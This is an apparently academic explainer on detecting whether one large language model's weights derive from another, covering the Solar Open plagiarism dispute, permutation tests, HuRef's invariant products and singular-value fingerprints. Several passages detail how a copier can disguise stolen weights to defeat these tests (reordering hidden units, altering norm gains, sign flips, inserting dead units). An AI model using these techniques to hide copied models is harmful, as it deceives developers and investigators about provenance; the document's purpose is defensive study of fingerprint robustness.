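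Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, but its value for unrelated weights depends on the average of their entries. The entries of a large weight matrix average about zero, so unrelated matrices have a cosine close to 0. If the 59 million entries of a gate matrix in Llama 3.1 8B were independent draws, its cosine with an unrelated matrix would typically differ from 0 by about 0.0001. Norm gains are nearly all positive, so even unrelated sets of gains have a cosine above 0.

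Take two independent vectors of d norm gains, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Their dot product is close to d × 1 × 1. The squared length of each is close to d × (1² + 0.2²), or 1.04d. The expected cosine is therefore about

d / 1.04d = 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96,

although the vectors have nothing to do with each other. If their ups and downs have correlation r, the cosine becomes (1 + 0.04r)/1.04. It reaches 1 when the patterns agree perfectly and falls only to 0.92 when they are exact opposites, as with (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). Everything the gains can reveal about descent is squeezed into that narrow range. The Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each vector's own mean before taking the cosine, which leaves r itself.

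### The Solar Open dispute

This arithmetic settled a public dispute in South Korea. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that the Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme that required them to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a similarity of 96.8 per cent between certain "LayerNorm" parameters, which are the norm gains. Two unrelated vectors would reach that figure if their standard deviations were about 18 per cent of their means.

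Upstage responded the next day with a livestreamed briefing. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and, as DigitalToday reported, called the similarity a statistical illusion. According to KoreaTechDesk, Upstage also presented Pearson correlations, which showed no shared pattern.

The norm gains make up about 0.0004 per cent of Solar Open, since its 48 layers have two sets of 4,096 gains each, or about 393,000 of the model's 100 billion parameters. Kim also argued, less convincingly, that the other 99.9996 per cent was therefore completely different from other models, but the figure shows only how little of the model Ko had compared. KoreaTechDesk misreported it as the share of parameters that matched.

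Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing "without more rigorously verifying the basis", DigitalToday reported. Ko's company, Sionic AI, then redid the comparison with controls. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds INTELLECT-3, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to the other models but has the same number of coordinates in its residual stream.

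| Pair | Cosine of norm gains | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By raw cosine, the Microsoft model resembles GLM more than Solar Open resembles GLM. With 4,096 coordinates, chance typically produces a Pearson correlation of up to about 0.016 in either direction, so 0.01 is unremarkable. Sionic AI also ruled out frozen gains as the reason for INTELLECT-3's perfect score, since over 90 per cent of the gains in each of the first three layers had changed during fine-tuning, though by very small amounts.

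Sionic AI correctly concluded that norm gains alone cannot show whether one model derives from another. This applies to the low correlation as much as to the high cosine. A copier can change the gains at will without affecting the outputs, so if anyone had suspected Upstage of deliberately disguising a copy, a correlation near 0 would not have ruled that out. The training records are better evidence on that point.

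The same programme soon produced a case in which high similarity did reflect reuse. Critics reported that the vision encoder in a Naver Cloud model, which turns images into input for the language model, had both a high cosine similarity and a high Pearson correlation with an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. On 15 January the ministry in charge let Upstage through to the next round and eliminated Naver, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*. The ministry required teams, at a minimum, to initialise the weights themselves and then train them, which is close to the statistical definition of independence.

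### A baseline from the model itself

Outside controls such as Phi-3.5-MoE are useful, but they have to be found and may differ from the suspect model in ways that matter. Sionic AI also built a control from the two disputed models by comparing every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. The average cosine was 0.9497 for layers with the same number and 0.9399 for layers with different numbers. If Solar Open's gains had come from GLM, this gap should have been much larger.

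Layers are an imperfect control because they are not interchangeable. Sionic AI observed that the gains tend to grow with depth, so layers at the same depth may look slightly more alike in any two models. Hidden units are a better control because their order is arbitrary when training starts and ordinary training treats them all the same way. If unit 5 of one model resembles unit 5 of another more than it resembles the other model's remaining units, the two models probably share an origin.

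Zhu and colleagues used this idea to obtain their p-values from 99 reorderings of Llama 2 7B. Their full test, PERMTEST, takes two models of the same architecture, θ₁ and θ₂, and any measure of similarity between them.

1. Compute the similarity of θ₁ and θ₂ as they stand. In the main example this is the L2 distance, summed over layers, with a minus sign so that larger means more similar.
2. Reorder the hidden units of θ₁ at random, in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged (T2). For the distance measure, Zhu and colleagues also reorder the coordinates of the residual stream (T1).
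3. Compute the similarity between this reordered copy and θ₂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T copies, and find the rank of the original among them.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to θ₂ as the original) / (T + 1),

with ties broken at random. (The pseudocode as printed would return 0 when the original beats every copy, but the theorem and the reported results agree with this formula.)

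For example, suppose the three hidden units of θ₁ have one weight each, 3, 7 and 9, and those of θ₂ have 3.1, 6.8 and 9.2. Of the six possible orders of θ₁, the original is the closest to θ₂. This is weak evidence, because with unrelated weights the original order would still be the closest one time in six. With ten units, the chance falls to about one in 3.6 million, and a real block has thousands of units.

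Reordering also removes what made the raw distance misleading. It does not change the length of either set of weights, so only the dot product a·b in the formula for ‖a − b‖² differs from copy to copy. Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that this kind of standardisation is why their test succeeds where Jiashu Xu and colleagues found that raw distance fails, and the formula supports this hypothesis. The test would also have prevented the norm-gain alarm. Reordering the gains does not change their mean or spread, so every copy would have had a cosine near 0.96 and the original would not have stood out.

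### Why the p-value is exact

This test requires only two conditions on how θ₁ was produced. Unlike most statistical tests, it assumes nothing about how its data, the distances between models, are distributed.

The first condition concerns the random starting weights: reordering the hidden units must leave their distribution unchanged. Standard initialisation meets it, because it draws the weights of every unit in a layer by the same rule. The other condition is that training commutes with reordering. If A is the training procedure, θ⁰ the starting weights and π a reordering, then

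π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰)).

Shuffling the units of the finished model gives the model that the same training would have produced from shuffled starting weights. Since the shuffled start was as likely as the real one, the shuffled model was as likely as the real model. The original and its shuffled copies are therefore exchangeable, so no statistical procedure could pick out the original from the set. If θ₂ is independent of θ₁, comparing them with θ₂ doesn't help either, and the original is equally likely to take any of the T + 1 ranks. This holds even if the two developers used the same data.

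Gradient descent and Adam, the most common training algorithm for language models, both satisfy the condition on training because their updates depend on a unit's gradients and not on its position. A procedure that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate the condition. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, would also violate it if the particular choices were treated as a fixed part of the procedure. Zhu and colleagues cover dropout with a version of the theorem for random training, and they note that developers of language models have mostly stopped using dropout.

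Sorting is a more realistic danger. If a compression tool sorted the residual coordinates of two independent models by the size of their norm gains, the gains would rise together, and a permutation test on them would falsely indicate that the models are related.

The theorem's conditions apply only to θ₁, so a developer who knows how its own model (θ₁) was produced can test a suspect model (θ₂) without trusting whoever supplied it.

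### A faster version

PERMTEST is slow when strong evidence is needed. With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, which is too lax a threshold for a large catalogue. Reaching a p-value of one in a million takes about a million comparisons of entire models.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure whose distribution for independent models is known in advance. For a single block, they compute the cosine similarity between every row of one model's up matrix U and every row of the other's. They then solve the assignment problem, which pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as large as possible. If the models are related, most rows should pair with the row in the same position. If they are independent, every pairing is equally likely, for the same reason that the original in PERMTEST is equally likely to take any rank.

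The Spearman correlation then measures how close the pairing is to the identity order. If row i pairs with row π(i) and there are h rows,

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

The correlation r is 1 when every row pairs with the row of the same number, and close to 0 for a random pairing. Its p-value comes from the standard test, which compares t = r √((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) with the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.

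With five rows, for example, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 has two rows out of place by one position each. The sum is 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the formula gives a p-value of about 0.019. Direct counting gives a larger p-value of 0.042, because 5 of the 120 possible orders have an r of at least 0.9. The formula is an approximation that is poor for five rows but very good for thousands. The extremely small p-values that the method produces for related models are best read as "practically impossible by chance", without putting much weight on the exponent.

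The method needs few recognisable units. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units per block, and pairing that many rows at random typically gives a Spearman correlation within about 0.01 of zero. If training has altered a copy so much that only 5 per cent of the units still pair with the unit of the same number and the rest pair at random, the correlation is about 0.05, and the p-value for that block alone is below one in ten million.

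Fisher's method combines the blocks. For L independent p-values, the sum

−2 (log p₁ + … + log p_L)

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom if the models are independent. Many weak signals can add up this way. If each of 32 blocks had an unimpressive p-value of 0.1, the combined value would be less than 2 × 10⁻⁸. The method requires the blocks' p-values to be independent of one another, and Zhu and colleagues prove that they are, because one can reorder the hidden units of each block separately.

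They also run the test on activations instead of weights. Each row then holds a hidden unit's values over input tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The pairing and the statistics stay the same.

### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tried all three versions on 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B. Twelve belong to the Llama 2 family. The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. Every related pair got the lowest possible p-value, 0.01, from the distance version, and a value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ from both matching versions. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as the theory predicts. These are some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B:

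| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Distance, 99 copies | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first generation) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
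| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The test correctly separates the two Vicuna models, which have different parent models. Llemma, a model for mathematics, is the hardest case in the table. Its developers trained it from Code Llama, itself a further-trained Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues count 750 billion training tokens between Llama 2 and Llemma, or 37.5 per cent of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. The matching still worked, so this training had not changed the hidden units beyond recognition. The matched-weights version of the test also linked the leaked Miqu model to Llama 2 70B.

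Zhu and colleagues tested whether training on the same data could make two models look alike without a common origin. They trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The twelve p-values from the three versions ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, with no sign of a drift towards zero as training went on. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and 18 billion tokens is a short run for a model of this size, but the theorem applies to runs of any length. Two models may well learn similar units from the same text, but nothing would put those units in the same positions.

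The method can be used in cases its guarantee doesn't cover. Zhu and colleagues also applied the matching to individual matrices of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model whose developers took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. In the first block, the p-value was 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the query matrices and 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrices, but 0.517 for the gate matrices and 0.716 for the up matrices. This suggests that the developers kept Mistral's attention weights there and replaced much of the MLP.

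But some of these figures are not exact p-values, because the rows of other matrices are not interchangeable as hidden units are. Each row of the embedding belongs to a particular token, and each row of Q or K to a particular rotary frequency, so independent models could have slightly similar row orders. This hardly matters for a value like 10⁻¹⁹⁰, but it matters more for the embedding's 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, because both vocabularies may list common tokens before rare ones.

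### What rewriting does to the test

These comparisons depend on the units keeping their original positions. To test what happens when the units move, Zhu and colleagues transformed three models using the output-preserving changes on their list, including a rotation of the residual stream and a reordering of the hidden units, and compared the results with Llama 2 7B.

| Rewritten model compared with Llama 2 7B | Matched weights | Matched activations |
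|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 0.517 | 0.323 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 0.688 | 0.857 |
| Nous-Hermes Llama 2 7B | 0.772 | 0.240 |

The rewritten Llama 2 gives the same outputs as the original, but the test detects no relation between them. The p-value for Vicuna 1.5 rose from a number too small for the computer to represent to 0.688. These six numbers don't distinguish the copies from models that other companies trained from scratch.

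Rotating the residual stream turns each row of U in a new direction, so its cosine with the original row falls to nearly 0 and the assignment has little information for matching rows. A rotation alone does not change what a hidden unit computes on the same text, so activations recorded on that text would still match. Reordering the units defeats both versions of the comparison, so the copier needs no other transformation.

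After a reordering, the assignment step still pairs every row of U with its true counterpart, and each pair has a cosine similarity of 1. But the Spearman correlation uses only the positions of the paired rows, which are now random.

The test's guarantee against false positives still holds, because the theorem requires no assumptions about θ₂. But the order of units in a randomly reordered copy carries no information about the order in θ₁, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as it is for an independent model. At a threshold of 0.01, the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a relation that exists, is therefore only 1% for such copies, the same as its false positive rate.

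A very low p-value is therefore strong evidence that the two models are not independent, no matter who supplied the suspect model, as long as the investigator knows how the other model was produced. A high p-value is evidence of independence only if nobody has rearranged the suspect model's weights, whether to disguise the model or to compress it. To handle rearranged weights, Zhu and colleagues use a second test that compares two pairings of the same units with each other, so the result doesn't depend on the units' positions.

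## Matrix products in which the changes cancel

An investigator can compute something that rearranging the units does not alter, which avoids having to track them. Multiplying the right weight matrices together cancels a copier's change to one matrix against its inverse in the next. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, built the first fingerprint for large language models on this idea. Boyi Zeng led both this work and the later work on AWM. Other papers often list HuRef's score as ICS, the cosine similarity of its "invariant terms".

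### Three products

Let X be a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of some chosen tokens. For each block, HuRef computes

query-key product: X Qᵀ K Xᵀ,
value-output product: X Vᵀ Oᵀ Xᵀ,
MLP product: X Uᵀ Dᵀ Xᵀ.

Each product is a square matrix with one row and one column per token. In the query-key product, the entry for tokens i and j is the dot product of Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ, which is roughly the attention score between the two tokens if their embeddings entered the block without normalisation or rotary position encoding. The other two products measure how far the block would move the residual stream towards token j when given token i, if the activation function were left out. The model never computes these values when it runs, but a fingerprint only has to stay the same when someone rewrites the weights without changing the outputs.

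Suppose a copier reorders the residual stream with R and the hidden units with P, and applies invertible maps M and N inside the attention heads. The norm gains move with their coordinates, and the new matrices are

X′ = XRᵀ,
Q′ = MQRᵀ and K′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀKRᵀ,
V′ = NVRᵀ and O′ = RON⁻¹,
U′ = PURᵀ and D′ = RDPᵀ.

The new query-key product is

X′Q′ᵀK′X′ᵀ
= (XRᵀ)(RQᵀMᵀ)((M⁻¹)ᵀKRᵀ)(RXᵀ)
= XQᵀ(Mᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ)KXᵀ
= XQᵀKXᵀ.

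The second step uses RᵀR = I at both ends, and the third uses Mᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ = (M⁻¹M)ᵀ = I. The other two products work the same way:

X′V′ᵀO′ᵀX′ᵀ = (XRᵀ)(RVᵀNᵀ)((N⁻¹)ᵀOᵀRᵀ)(RXᵀ) = XVᵀOᵀXᵀ,
X′U′ᵀD′ᵀX′ᵀ = (XRᵀ)(RUᵀPᵀ)(PDᵀRᵀ)(RXᵀ) = XUᵀDᵀXᵀ.

The order of the heads does not matter either, because each attention product is a sum over heads. When several query heads share one key matrix, its rows have to be repeated before multiplying.

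The embeddings at both ends remove R. Without them, QᵀK would become RQᵀKRᵀ. Some later fingerprints instead remove R by keeping only the singular values of such a product.

### Which tokens to use

Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each product over the whole vocabulary would have about a billion entries. The products would also differ in size between models, since developers often add tokens when adapting a model to another language.

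HuRef therefore runs each model's tokenizer over the same large collection of text, discards every token that never appears, and keeps the 4,096 rarest of those that remain. Each product has about 16.8 million entries, whatever the size of the model. Discarding unseen tokens removes those added for a new language, provided the text contains little of that language. Rare tokens are useful because further training changes their embeddings least. The fingerprint is the three products from each of the last two blocks, about 100 million numbers, and HuRef compares two models by the cosine similarity of these numbers.

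The comparison assumes that row 500 stands for the same token in both models. If their tokenizers differ, row 500 usually stands for a different token in each, and the score will be low even if the rest of the weights are related.

### The original experiments

Zeng and colleagues first compared the first-generation Llama 7B with ten models derived from it and four independent ones, using both the raw weights and the products. Some of the results were:

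| Compared with Llama 7B | Related? | Cosine of all weights | Cosine of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Yes | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 0.9987 | 0.9942 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Yes | 0.9974 | 0.9357 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | Yes | 0.9958 | 0.9135 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.0116 | 0.0032 |
| InternLM | No | 0.0120 | 0.0003 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 0.0151 | 0.0316 |

The products change faster than the weights because each one multiplies four matrices and combines the changes in all four. Long additional training weakens the signal further. The two Chinese models had an enlarged vocabulary and further training on 20 gigabytes of text. BiLLa, another derived model trained further in a new language, scored 0.826 against Llama 7B. The lowest published score for any pair in a family of 14 models was 0.756, between BiLLa and Chinese-Alpaca. Six other base models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters,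 each scored about 0.99 or higher against two models derived from it.

Zeng and colleagues also compared 24 independent models with one another. Most scores were close to zero, but OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of a Meta model, scored 0.463. Two sizes of Galactica, another Meta model, scored 0.185, and GPT-2 Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B scored 0.181.

Independent models can get scores like these because a product is indexed by tokens, and a token means much the same thing in every model that uses it. The coordinates of raw weights are arbitrary, so there is no reason for them to match across independent models. The average of a product's entries may also raise the scores. If the embeddings of rare tokens share a common component, it shifts every entry in the same direction, which inflates the cosine, as happens with norm gains. On these models, the highest score for an independent pair is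 0.463 and the lowest for a related pair is 0.756. That gap is still wide, but it is much narrower than the gap for raw weights.

Shared training data alone do not seem to produce a high score. Zeng and colleagues trained four GPT-NeoX models of 350 million parameters with the same architecture and batches but different random seeds, and the pairs scored between 0.021 and 0.024. In a separate pretraining run, the model's weights changed direction less later in training. The cosine similarity between the weights at 10,000 and 60,000 steps was 0.56, compared with 0.94 between 310,000 and 360,000 steps. A copy of a finished model should therefore be easier to recognise than one taken early in training and completed elsewhere.

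HuRef also reports an attempt to train the resemblance away by fine-tuning Llama 7B on Alpaca's data with a penalty that pushed the cosine with the original weights towards zero. When the cosine had fallen to 0.971, the average score on eight benchmarks had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3, and at 0.872 it was 33.4, close to the score from guessing. This is evidence that a copier can't easily remove the resemblance by this kind of training. But a copier doesn't need to train, because reordering the hidden units lowers the cosine without changing the outputs, which is why HuRef uses matrix products.

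*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) later tested HuRef on 48 derived models from six families. HuRef picked the right base model every time, while two methods based on planted triggers succeeded in 52.1 and 58.3 per cent of cases. Picking the closest base model is easier than deciding whether a suspect is related to any of the candidates, and the test does not show how often HuRef would wrongly link independent models.

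### The picture and the proof

HuRef, short for "human-readable fingerprint", turns the products into a picture of a dog. A small convolutional encoder reduces the six matrices to 512 numbers. StyleGAN2, an existing image generator trained on photographs of dogs, turns those numbers into an image. Images from related models should show dogs of similar breed, pose and colouring.

Zeng and colleagues trained the encoder only on random matrices multiplied together in the same pattern as the real products. They trained it to give similar numbers to a product and a slightly altered copy of it, and dissimilar numbers to unrelated products. They used a second network to push the numbers towards the bell-shaped distribution that StyleGAN2 takes as input. Since the training needs no real models, anyone can train a new encoder if a developer has adjusted a model to evade the old one.

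The picture is meant for owners who keep their weights secret. In the 2023 version of HuRef, these owners also had to publish the products, but products leak information. For example, GPT-2 Large's residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, so its products have rank at most 1,280, and their rank can reveal the model's width. In the version Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, owners publish the picture and keep the products private.

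In one study, 72 college-educated participants answered 51 questions each, and 94.74 per cent of the answers were correct. According to the presentation, StyleGAN2 sometimes draws similar dogs for dissimilar models, or dissimilar dogs for very similar ones. An investigator who has both sets of weights does not need the picture, because the cosine similarity is more precise.

Secrecy also gives owners an opportunity to cheat. An owner could publish a random dog, or fingerprint one model and serve another to customers. The NeurIPS version addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing others that a computation is correct without showing them its inputs. It works in three steps:

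1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The owner proves that the fingerprint comes from the committed weights, and separately that the model's answers do.
3. The public checks both proofs and confirms that they refer to the same commitment.

The proofs show which weights the owner used but not where they came from. A copier can rewrite stolen weights, commit to the rewritten version and prove everything honestly, so the scheme depends on the products staying the same under every rewriting the copier might try.

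### Breaking the products with new norm gains

Zeng and colleagues stated in 2023 that their list of rewritings included every one that preserves both the architecture and the outputs. However, their equations omit the normalisation "to reduce clutter", and so also omit the norm gains, which Zhu and colleagues used to break the fingerprint.

They combine a rotation R of the residual stream (T3) with new gains g′ in place of g (T5):

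X′ = XRᵀ,
Q′ = Q diag(g) Rᵀ diag(1/g′), and likewise for K, V, G and U,
O′ = RO and D′ = RD.

Substituting them into the query-key product gives

X′Q′ᵀK′X′ᵀ = X F QᵀK Fᵀ Xᵀ, where F = Rᵀ diag(1/g′) R diag(g).

If R only reorders coordinates and the gains move with them, F is the identity and the product is unchanged. In general, F is not the identity and the product changes. The value-output product becomes X F VᵀOᵀ Xᵀ, with F on one side only, because O writes to the stream and has no gains to absorb. The MLP product changes in the same way, except that F comes from the gains of the block's second normalisation.

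The formula shows that the new gains alone are enough for the break, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as needing the rotation too. Without a rotation, F is diag(g/g′), which the copier can choose freely. If the copier rotates the stream but sets all the new gains to 1, R drops out and F is diag(g).

In a small example, two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), both gains are 1, and QᵀK has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The embedding matrix X is the identity, so the query-key product is also QᵀK. Changing the second gain to −1 and flipping the sign of the second column in Q and K leaves the queries and keys unchanged, but the product now has rows (1, −2) and (−3, 4), and its cosine with the original is 4/30, or about 0.13. Using a second gain of 10 and dividing the original second columns by 10 avoids a negative gain, which might look suspicious, and still lowers the cosine to 0.42.

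Zhu and colleagues computed the products for the same three rewritten models on which their position-based tests had failed. They inferred from HuRef's experiments that its MLP product uses the gate matrix G instead of U.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Query-key | Value-output | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| Nous-Hermes Llama 2 7B | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
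| Llama 7B (first generation) | No | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| AmberChat | No | 0.129 | −0.009 | 0.020 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 7B, rewritten | Yes | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| Vicuna 1.5, rewritten | Yes | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Nous-Hermes, rewritten | Yes | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.106 |

Rewriting Llama 2 lowered its three scores from 1 to about 0.1 or less without changing its outputs. On the query-key product, the rewritten model scored below all three independent models.

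All three rewritten models scored slightly higher on the other two products than any independent model did, perhaps because F disturbs these products on one side instead of two. An investigator could hardly rely on so small a difference, because the comparison included only three independent models, the two independent OPT models had scored 0.463, and a copier could choose more uneven gains.

*HuRef* was last revised on 7 January 2025, before Zhu and colleagues published their attack in February, so it doesn't respond to the attack. AWM later claimed that RMSNorm rules out general rotations. Even if that were right, HuRef's products would still be vulnerable, because new gains change them without any rotation.

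### Folding the gains back in

The algebra also suggests a repair. Before forming the products, multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by the gains in front of it:

Q̂ = Q diag(g), K̂ = K diag(g), V̂ = V diag(g), Û = U diag(g),

using the gains of the second normalisation for U. For the rewritten model the new gains then cancel,

Q̂′ = Q′ diag(g′) = Q diag(g) Rᵀ = Q̂Rᵀ,

and the rotation cancels as a reordering did before:

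X′Q̂′ᵀK̂′X′ᵀ = (XRᵀ)(RQ̂ᵀ)(K̂Rᵀ)(RXᵀ) = XQ̂ᵀK̂Xᵀ.

The value-output and MLP products follow in the same way. In the small example, folding the gain of −1 into Q and K flips their second columns back and restores the original product. The repair takes one multiplication per weight. It is derived from the algebra, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it on their rewritten models. It also assumes that the gains stand directly before the matrices that absorb them, as they do in Llama models. For LayerNorm models, the mean of each token's embedding must also be subtracted, because the normalisation discards that mean and a copier could therefore change it without changing the outputs.

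An MLP product that uses the gate matrix G is still vulnerable to sign flips after folding. The product GᵀDᵀ is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, formed from the unit's row of G and its column of D. A copier can flip the signs of half the rows of U and the matching columns of D without changing the outputs. This changes the sign of half the terms in the sum, and the resemblance to the original largely disappears. If the product uses U instead of G, the two sign changes in each affected term cancel. With this substitution and the gains folded in, the three products withstand all six transformations on Zhu and colleagues' list, as well as the maps between V and O.

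A copier can still disturb two of the products by enlarging the model. An added hidden unit whose row in G is zero contributes nothing to the output, because SiLU and GELU both turn 0 into 0. Its row of U and column of D can therefore hold any numbers, and enough of them would outweigh the original weights in the MLP product. An extra attention head with zeros in O could do the same to the query-key product. Both additions leave rows or columns of zeros that an investigator can find and remove.

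The value-output product is harder to change. When the input is a single token, every head puts all its attention on that token, so the attention layer adds exactly OV̂n to the stream, where n is the stream divided by its root mean square. The layer's behaviour on one-token inputs therefore determines the matrix OV̂. Apart from rotating the stream, which the product cancels, a copier can change OV̂ only by changing what the layer computes, and other layers would then have to compensate.

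## Singular values and other summary statistics of the weights

HuRef can compare only models that share a vocabulary, because it uses the embeddings of chosen tokens to cancel a rotation of the residual stream. The rotation doesn't change singular values, so comparing them requires no tokens. They also reduce a matrix to a list of numbers, which lets an investigator compare models with different tokenizers, widths and depths. But independent models can have similar lists, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways.

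### What changes a matrix's singular values

The squares of a matrix W's singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies WᵀWv = λv. Suppose a copier replaces W with W′ = AWB, where A and B are orthogonal. Because AᵀA = I,

W′ᵀW′ = BᵀWᵀAᵀAWB = Bᵀ(WᵀW)B.

Multiplying a weight matrix W on either side by orthogonal matrices leaves its singular values unchanged. Let W′ = AWB, where A and B are orthogonal. If WᵀWv = λv, then W′ᵀW′(Bᵀv) = λ(Bᵀv), so both matrices have the same values of λ, and the singular values are their square roots. Reordering the rows or columns of W is a special case, since permutation matrices are orthogonal.

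The singular values of a 2 × 2 matrix are determined by the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of their squares, and the absolute value of its determinant, which equals their product. If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its squared entries add up to 10 and its determinant is 3, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Rotating the input by a quarter turn changes the rows to (1, −2) and (2, −1), but the sum is still 10 and the determinant is still 3, so the singular values are the same.

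Now suppose the copier halves the second norm gain in front of W, from 1 to 0.5, and doubles W's second column to compensate. The model's outputs stay the same, but W's rows become (2, 2) and (1, 4). The squared entries now sum to 25 and the determinant is 6, so the singular values are about 4.84 and 1.24. Doubling W's second row instead would give the same singular values, and a copier can double a row of the up matrix U by halving the matching column of D. The ratio between the two values also changes, from 3 to 3.9, so dividing both by a common factor would not undo the change. Only uniform scaling, which multiplies every entry by the same number, preserves the ratios.

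Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, measured how much unequal scaling harms fingerprints based on singular values. They trained small networks with residual connections, made fine-tuned, pruned and quantized copies, and compared singular values across 52 pairs of models. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random related pair looks more similar than a random unrelated pair. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 1.0, and it stayed there when the hidden units were reordered. When Thakur and Khoury multiplied each unit's incoming weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, the AUROC fell to 0.0, meaning that the rescaled copies looked less similar to their originals than independent models did.

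### Spectra of matrix products

An investigator can avoid that problem by multiplying matrices before computing their singular values, so that the changes a copier makes between them cancel. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes GhostSpec, a method that computes the singular values of two products in every block, QᵀK and OV. These are HuRef's attention products without the embeddings.

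Wang and colleagues prove that the product of Q and K stays the same under the maps between them that rotary encoding permits, and that the product of V and O stays the same under any invertible map between them. They also compared using the products with using the four matrices separately, on a fine-tuned Llama 2 whose weights they had rescaled and permuted. The products gave a similarity of 0.976, and the separate matrices gave 0.259.

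The whole list of singular values, the spectrum, contains many small values that fine-tuning changes easily. GhostSpec therefore keeps only the largest ones, and uses the effective rank to decide how many. If pⱼ is the jth singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ).

The effective rank is 4 for four equal values, and about 1.75 for the values 3 and 1 from the example. For each pair of blocks, GhostSpec cuts both spectra to the smaller of their effective ranks, rescales each so that its remaining values run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between them.

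The two models may have different numbers of layers, because a copier can delete or insert some. GhostSpec assigns each layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, keeping them in order, and adds a penalty ρ for every layer it skips in between. If D(i, j) is the distance between layer i of one model and layer j of the other, the cheapest assignment that ends with this pair costs

C(i, j) = D(i, j) + min [C(i − 1, k) + ρ(j − k − 1)],

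where the minimum runs over the layers k before j. Suppose someone deletes the third of five layers. The remaining four then match layers 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the original, at the cost of one penalty and four small distances.

Wang and colleagues tested this alignment on seven models whose depth differs from that of Llama 2 7B, five of them derived from it. The average scores of the related and unrelated models differed by 0.919. With the penalty set to zero, the difference was 0.921, so the separation comes from the ordered matching rather than the penalty.

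GhostSpec converts the average distance d along the best path into a similarity,

1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−1000(d − 0.00371))).

Two identical models have d = 0 and score 0.976, the maximum. The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of about 0.002. A quicker version of the method reduces each layer's spectra to their averages and correlates the resulting sequences.

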